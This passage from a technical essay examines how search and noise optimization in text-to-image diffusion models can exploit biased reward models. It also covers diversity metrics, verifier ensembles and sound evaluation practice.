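A simple example shows how selection can have this effect. Suppose half of a model's pictures of a dog breed show only the head and half show the whole animal. Both kinds are equally good, but the classifier scores the heads one standard deviation higher on average. If scores within each kind are normally distributed with the same spread, about 94% of the images chosen by best-of-100 will show only the head. Each image may be excellent, so scoring images individually can't reveal the imbalance.

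This matters to someone who wants several options for the same prompt or is building a collection, but not to someone who wants one picture of a dog.

Ma and colleagues suggested verifiers that score the whole set of images, and tested a simple version. Starting from 1,024 random images, they repeatedly added the batch of candidates that gave the set the lowest FID, until the set had 50,000 images. FID improved substantially with more search. Because FID was both the verifier and the measure of success, this shows that search can optimize a property of a set, but not that the set was better in other respects.

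### The trade-off between looks and accuracy

The DrawBench experiment of Ma and colleagues shows two verifiers pulling in opposite directions. These are the results for FLUX.1-dev with 96 candidates per prompt:

| Selected by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
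| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |

Searching with either verifier raised that verifier's score and lowered the other's by 2% to 3%. Gemini's grade, which wasn't used in the search, rose in both cases, so selection helped more than each verifier's bias hurt. Ma and colleagues contrast this with fine-tuning on the same two scores, which in earlier work could make a model produce a single type of high-scoring image. With selection, every chosen image is still an ordinary sample from the generator.

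A different judge might have scored the images differently, because Gemini also graded originality and emotional effect. Under those criteria, a striking picture that departs from the prompt can gain more than it loses. Selecting by the aesthetic predictor lowered most scores on T2I-CompBench, which checks only correctness.

Some biases concern what the picture shows. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) scored pictures of faces, using the caption "a photo of a face" for models that need one. PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, all trained on human preferences, gave higher scores to more attractive faces. Many of these models started from CLIP, which served as a control, so the researchers suspect that the bias comes from the preference training. A search that uses one of these models to pick the best of 100 portraits of a farmer will therefore tend to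 return an unusually attractive farmer, even if the prompt doesn't call for one.

### What gradients can add

Ye and colleagues used Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) on SDXL to maximize PickScore and inspected the images every five steps. In one example, the score rose from 21.81 to 25.07 in 30 steps, and in another from 23.46 to 26.83. As the scores rose, unnatural fine-grained patterns appeared in textured areas and the images deteriorated badly. The researchers say that reward models are overly sensitive to such patterns, which gradient-based optimization can find directly. They report that DNO's penalty on unusual noise did not solve the problem.

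This seems to conflict with the D-Flow paper's argument that following a gradient through the sampler adds very little fine detail, but that argument covers one small step, while DNO takes many. DNO also changes the noise added late in sampling, when few denoising steps remain to smooth it out, so it may be able to put fine patterns into the image almost directly. A method that changes only the initial noise is less able to do this.

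Ye and colleagues show only a few examples, so it's unclear how often the artifacts occur. The amounts of optimization also differed. The DNO examples ended with PickScores between 25 and 27, while Ye and colleagues' own method, Spectral Evolution Search, averaged 23.97 with SDXL. DNO might have produced clean images if it had stopped at a similar score.

The Spectral Evolution Search paper leaves DNO out of its main comparisons. When each search method maximized one of five scores, Spectral Evolution Search generally beat the others on the remaining four as well, so it probably wasn't only exploiting errors peculiar to one verifier. However, four of the five scores (CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor) use a version of CLIP to process the image, so an image that exploits a weakness in CLIP could score higher on several of them at once.

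Restricting the search to low frequencies stops it from adjusting the high frequencies of the initial noise, and Ye and colleagues credit this restriction with preventing fine-grained artifacts. The search can still change the layout, lighting and colours, so it can exploit a verifier that overrates certain compositions or saturated colours.

### Does noise optimization reduce variety?

Eyring and colleagues found the opposite with ReNO. They generated images from 50 seeds for each of about 100 prompts, then used LPIPS and DINO to compare images from the same prompt. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look.

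| Generator | LPIPS figure | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.382 | 0.770 |
| SD-Turbo with ReNO | 0.246 | 0.712 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 steps | 0.243 | 0.623 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.391 | 0.835 |
| SDXL-Turbo with ReNO | 0.291 | 0.763 |
| SDXL, 50 steps | 0.351 | 0.700 |

Eyring and colleagues treat both the DINO and LPIPS columns as similarities, so lower figures mean more variety. LPIPS is normally a distance, and if the figures were distances, ReNO would have made the images more alike. They probably converted the distance into a similarity. The 50-step models are more varied than their one-step versions according to DINO, and their LPIPS figures are also lower, which makes sense only if lower means more varied. The DINO column supports the claim even without LPIPS.

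The paper suggests that optimization increases variety by adding structure to each noise array, which makes the arrays differ more than random ones. Another possible reason is that each run starts from a different array and usually ends at a nearby peak of the reward. A noise refiner trained on the same four rewards slightly reduced variety, perhaps because one network learns a similar correction for every array. Neither measure of variety distinguishes useful differences from errors, so images with different flaws would also count as varied.

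Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, optimize the noise for variety directly, using generators that take one or a few steps:

1. Draw four noise arrays and generate an image from each.
2. Compute a combined objective from the images' average quality, the variety of the set, and the same norm penalty that ReNO uses.
3. Change all four arrays along the gradient, then repeat.
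4. Stop when the variety reaches a target or the compute budget runs out.

With FLUX-schnell, the program also undoes recent changes to any image whose quality score falls below a threshold.

The simplest measure of variety is the average distance between pairs of images, but one odd image can inflate it. If three of four images are identical and the fourth has nothing in common with them, half of the six pairs are as different as possible, so the average distance is half of its maximum. The *Vendi score* instead estimates the number of different images, from 1 to 4 in this case. It divides the similarity matrix by the number of images, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues. Here the nonzero eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼, which gives a score of 1.75. Another measure, based on *determinantal point processes* (DPP), uses the determinant of the similarity matrix, which is zero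 if any two images are identical.

In a user study with SDXL-Turbo, people preferred the sets optimized with DPP or Vendi to those optimized with the average DINO distance. These are the results on GenEval prompts when the program maximized the DPP measure and HPSv2. DreamSim, a learned measure of visual difference, was not part of the optimization:

| Generator | Vendi score | DreamSim distance | HPSv2 |
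|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 2.00 → 4.00 | 0.262 → 0.457 | 0.284 → 0.292 |
| FLUX-schnell | 2.01 → 2.75 | 0.307 → 0.446 | 0.304 → 0.293 |

The perfect Vendi score for SDXL-Turbo may be partly a result of verifier hacking. A perfect score means the four images had no measurable similarity in DINO's features, which is odd for four pictures of the same subject. The Vendi score uses the same features as the DPP measure, so it isn't independent evidence. The increase in DreamSim distance is more convincing.

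The optimization mostly changed the lowest third of the noise's frequencies. Harrington and colleagues therefore tried starting from *pink noise*, which has more power at low frequencies. Even without optimization, mild pink noise raised the DreamSim distance for FLUX-schnell from 0.307 to 0.362, while HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.297. Stronger versions reduced image quality.

### Using several verifiers

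Combining verifiers helps only as far as their errors differ. Suppose four verifiers each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.76 with quality, and choosing the image with the highest average score out of 100 improves quality by 1.90 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 for one verifier. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the gain is only 1.48. Even an unlimited number of such verifiers would raise it only to 1.59.

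Eyring and colleagues compared SD-Turbo images optimized for CLIPScore alone with images optimized for ReNO's four rewards, using 150 prompts from T2I-CompBench:

| Optimized for | CLIPScore | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.362 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 61.8 |
| CLIPScore | 0.483 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 79.6 |
| Four rewards | 0.437 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 82.8 |

Optimizing CLIPScore alone produced the highest CLIPScores, but optimizing the combination produced more accurate images in every category. Part of this advantage may again come from ImageReward's relationship to the benchmark's grader.

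An ensemble of verifiers can't correct an error that all of them share. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used scores for aesthetics, human preference and fit to the prompt. Each score had its own biases, but none adequately penalized structural artifacts, and models fine-tuned on these scores kept producing such artifacts. A search that uses several of these scores also fails to penalize them adequately.

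*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines four components. A preference model scores overall quality, a second component checks that the requested content is present, and a third penalizes unwanted additions. The fourth penalizes forms of reward hacking that the developers have observed, although new forms could still go unnoticed.

One of the method's preference models learned from about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. During training, the developers randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added pixel noise, to make the scores less sensitive to the kinds of details that a gradient can exploit. The method is for fine-tuning, but a search could use the same scores.

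### Searching less or selecting more cautiously

The simplest safeguard is to stop early, as ReNO does after 50 steps, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the example with defective images, 100 candidates are better than 10 and far better than 1,000, yet the scores alone don't show this because they keep rising. A user has to try several budgets and look at the winning images from each, or check them with a second judge.

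*Soft best-of-n* picks a candidate at random, with a higher probability for higher-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one. In the robot experiments, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that soft selection and calibrated weights reduced reward hacking in some conditions, but neither worked for every kind of verifier error.

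*From Curiosity to Caution* applies *pessimism*, the reinforcement learning principle of assuming a lower value where an estimate is uncertain. With its method, accuracy on GSM8k math problems kept improving as the number of candidates grew. The method aims to be less strict than earlier safeguards, which could reject better answers just for being slightly unusual. This would matter for images too, since a user may want an unusual picture. But a math answer is either right or wrong, so the result may not carry over to image quality.

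### What can be guaranteed with a faulty verifier

Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, study searches that score unfinished images and can therefore drop a candidate that would have turned out well. Jeon and Tao's sampler can go back and reconsider. It moves between several noise levels:

1. From the current image, generate candidates for the next cleaner level by denoising and for the next noisier level by adding noise.
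2. Weight each move by the geometric mean of the verifier's estimates for the images at both ends. For a move between a finished image and the first noisy level above it, use only the finished image's reward.
3. Compare the total weights in the two directions to decide whether to move, stay or turn around.
4. If the decision is to move, choose a candidate in proportion to its weight.

In the long run, the sampler produces each finished image $x$ with probability

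$$\pi^\star(x) = \frac{r(x)\,\pi_0(x)}{Z}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the generator's ordinary distribution, $r$ the final reward and $Z$ the average reward. Errors in the scores of unfinished images do not change this result.

This is because a random walker on a network that chooses each path in proportion to its weight spends time at each place in proportion to the total weight of the paths that meet there. A finished image connects only to the next noisier level, and the total weight of those paths is $r(x)\,\pi_0(x)$. Bad estimates elsewhere can slow the walk, but they don't change how the walker divides its time among finished images. Jeon and Tao also prove that the sampler converges exponentially fast under certain conditions, with a better guaranteed rate when the intermediate estimates are more accurate.

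The guarantee requires the program to compute the final reward $r$ exactly, but $r$ can still differ from people's judgments. If $r$ is a reward model that overrates attractive faces, the sampler will produce too many attractive faces. The method therefore solves unreliable early scores but not verifier hacking in the finished images. The guarantee also requires the denoising and noise-adding moves to match each other exactly, which a trained network only approximates.

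Still, the target limits how much harm a bad reward can do. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average $Z$, no image can become more than $1/Z$ times as common as before. With an average reward of 0.2, an overrated image becomes at most five times as common, and running the sampler longer brings the results closer to this fixed target instead of raising the reward indefinitely. This limit no longer applies if a user keeps only the highest-scoring image from a long run. The long-run guarantee also doesn't apply to the limited-budget search version used in Jeon and Tao's image experiments, where rewards kept rising after those of other methods had levelled off.

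### What a sound evaluation needs

Search almost always raises the score on the metric it optimizes, whatever that metric measures. Even if the score has no relation to quality, the best of 100 images will score 2.51 standard deviations above average, just as it would with a perfect verifier. The increase shows that the search optimizes the metric, but not that anyone would prefer the images.

A second score is a useful check only if its errors differ from those of the first. If two scores have a correlation of 0.6 among images for the same prompt, and both are normally distributed, searching on one raises the other by about 1.5 standard deviations, even if the correlation comes entirely from shared errors. An object detector is therefore a better check on a CLIP-based search than another CLIP-based score, at least for prompts about objects. Human ratings are better still for judging appearance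 and finding unexpected defects, provided the raters don't know which method made each image.

The comparison should include best-of-n with the same total running time, counting backward passes and scoring. Comparing methods at the same verifier score also helps, because a lightly optimized image may win only because it has fewer artifacts. Testing several budgets can show where quality starts to fall. Measuring variety requires several images per prompt, since a single image can hide the loss of recall that Ma and colleagues found.

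The evaluation also needs enough different prompts. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate of 55% is only two standard errors above an even result, and asking many people about the same few prompts provides less information than asking about 400 different ones. It should also use prompts and judges that researchers did not use to develop the method. If they used a judge to choose the number of steps or the reward weights, its errors influenced the method, and it is no longer an independent check.
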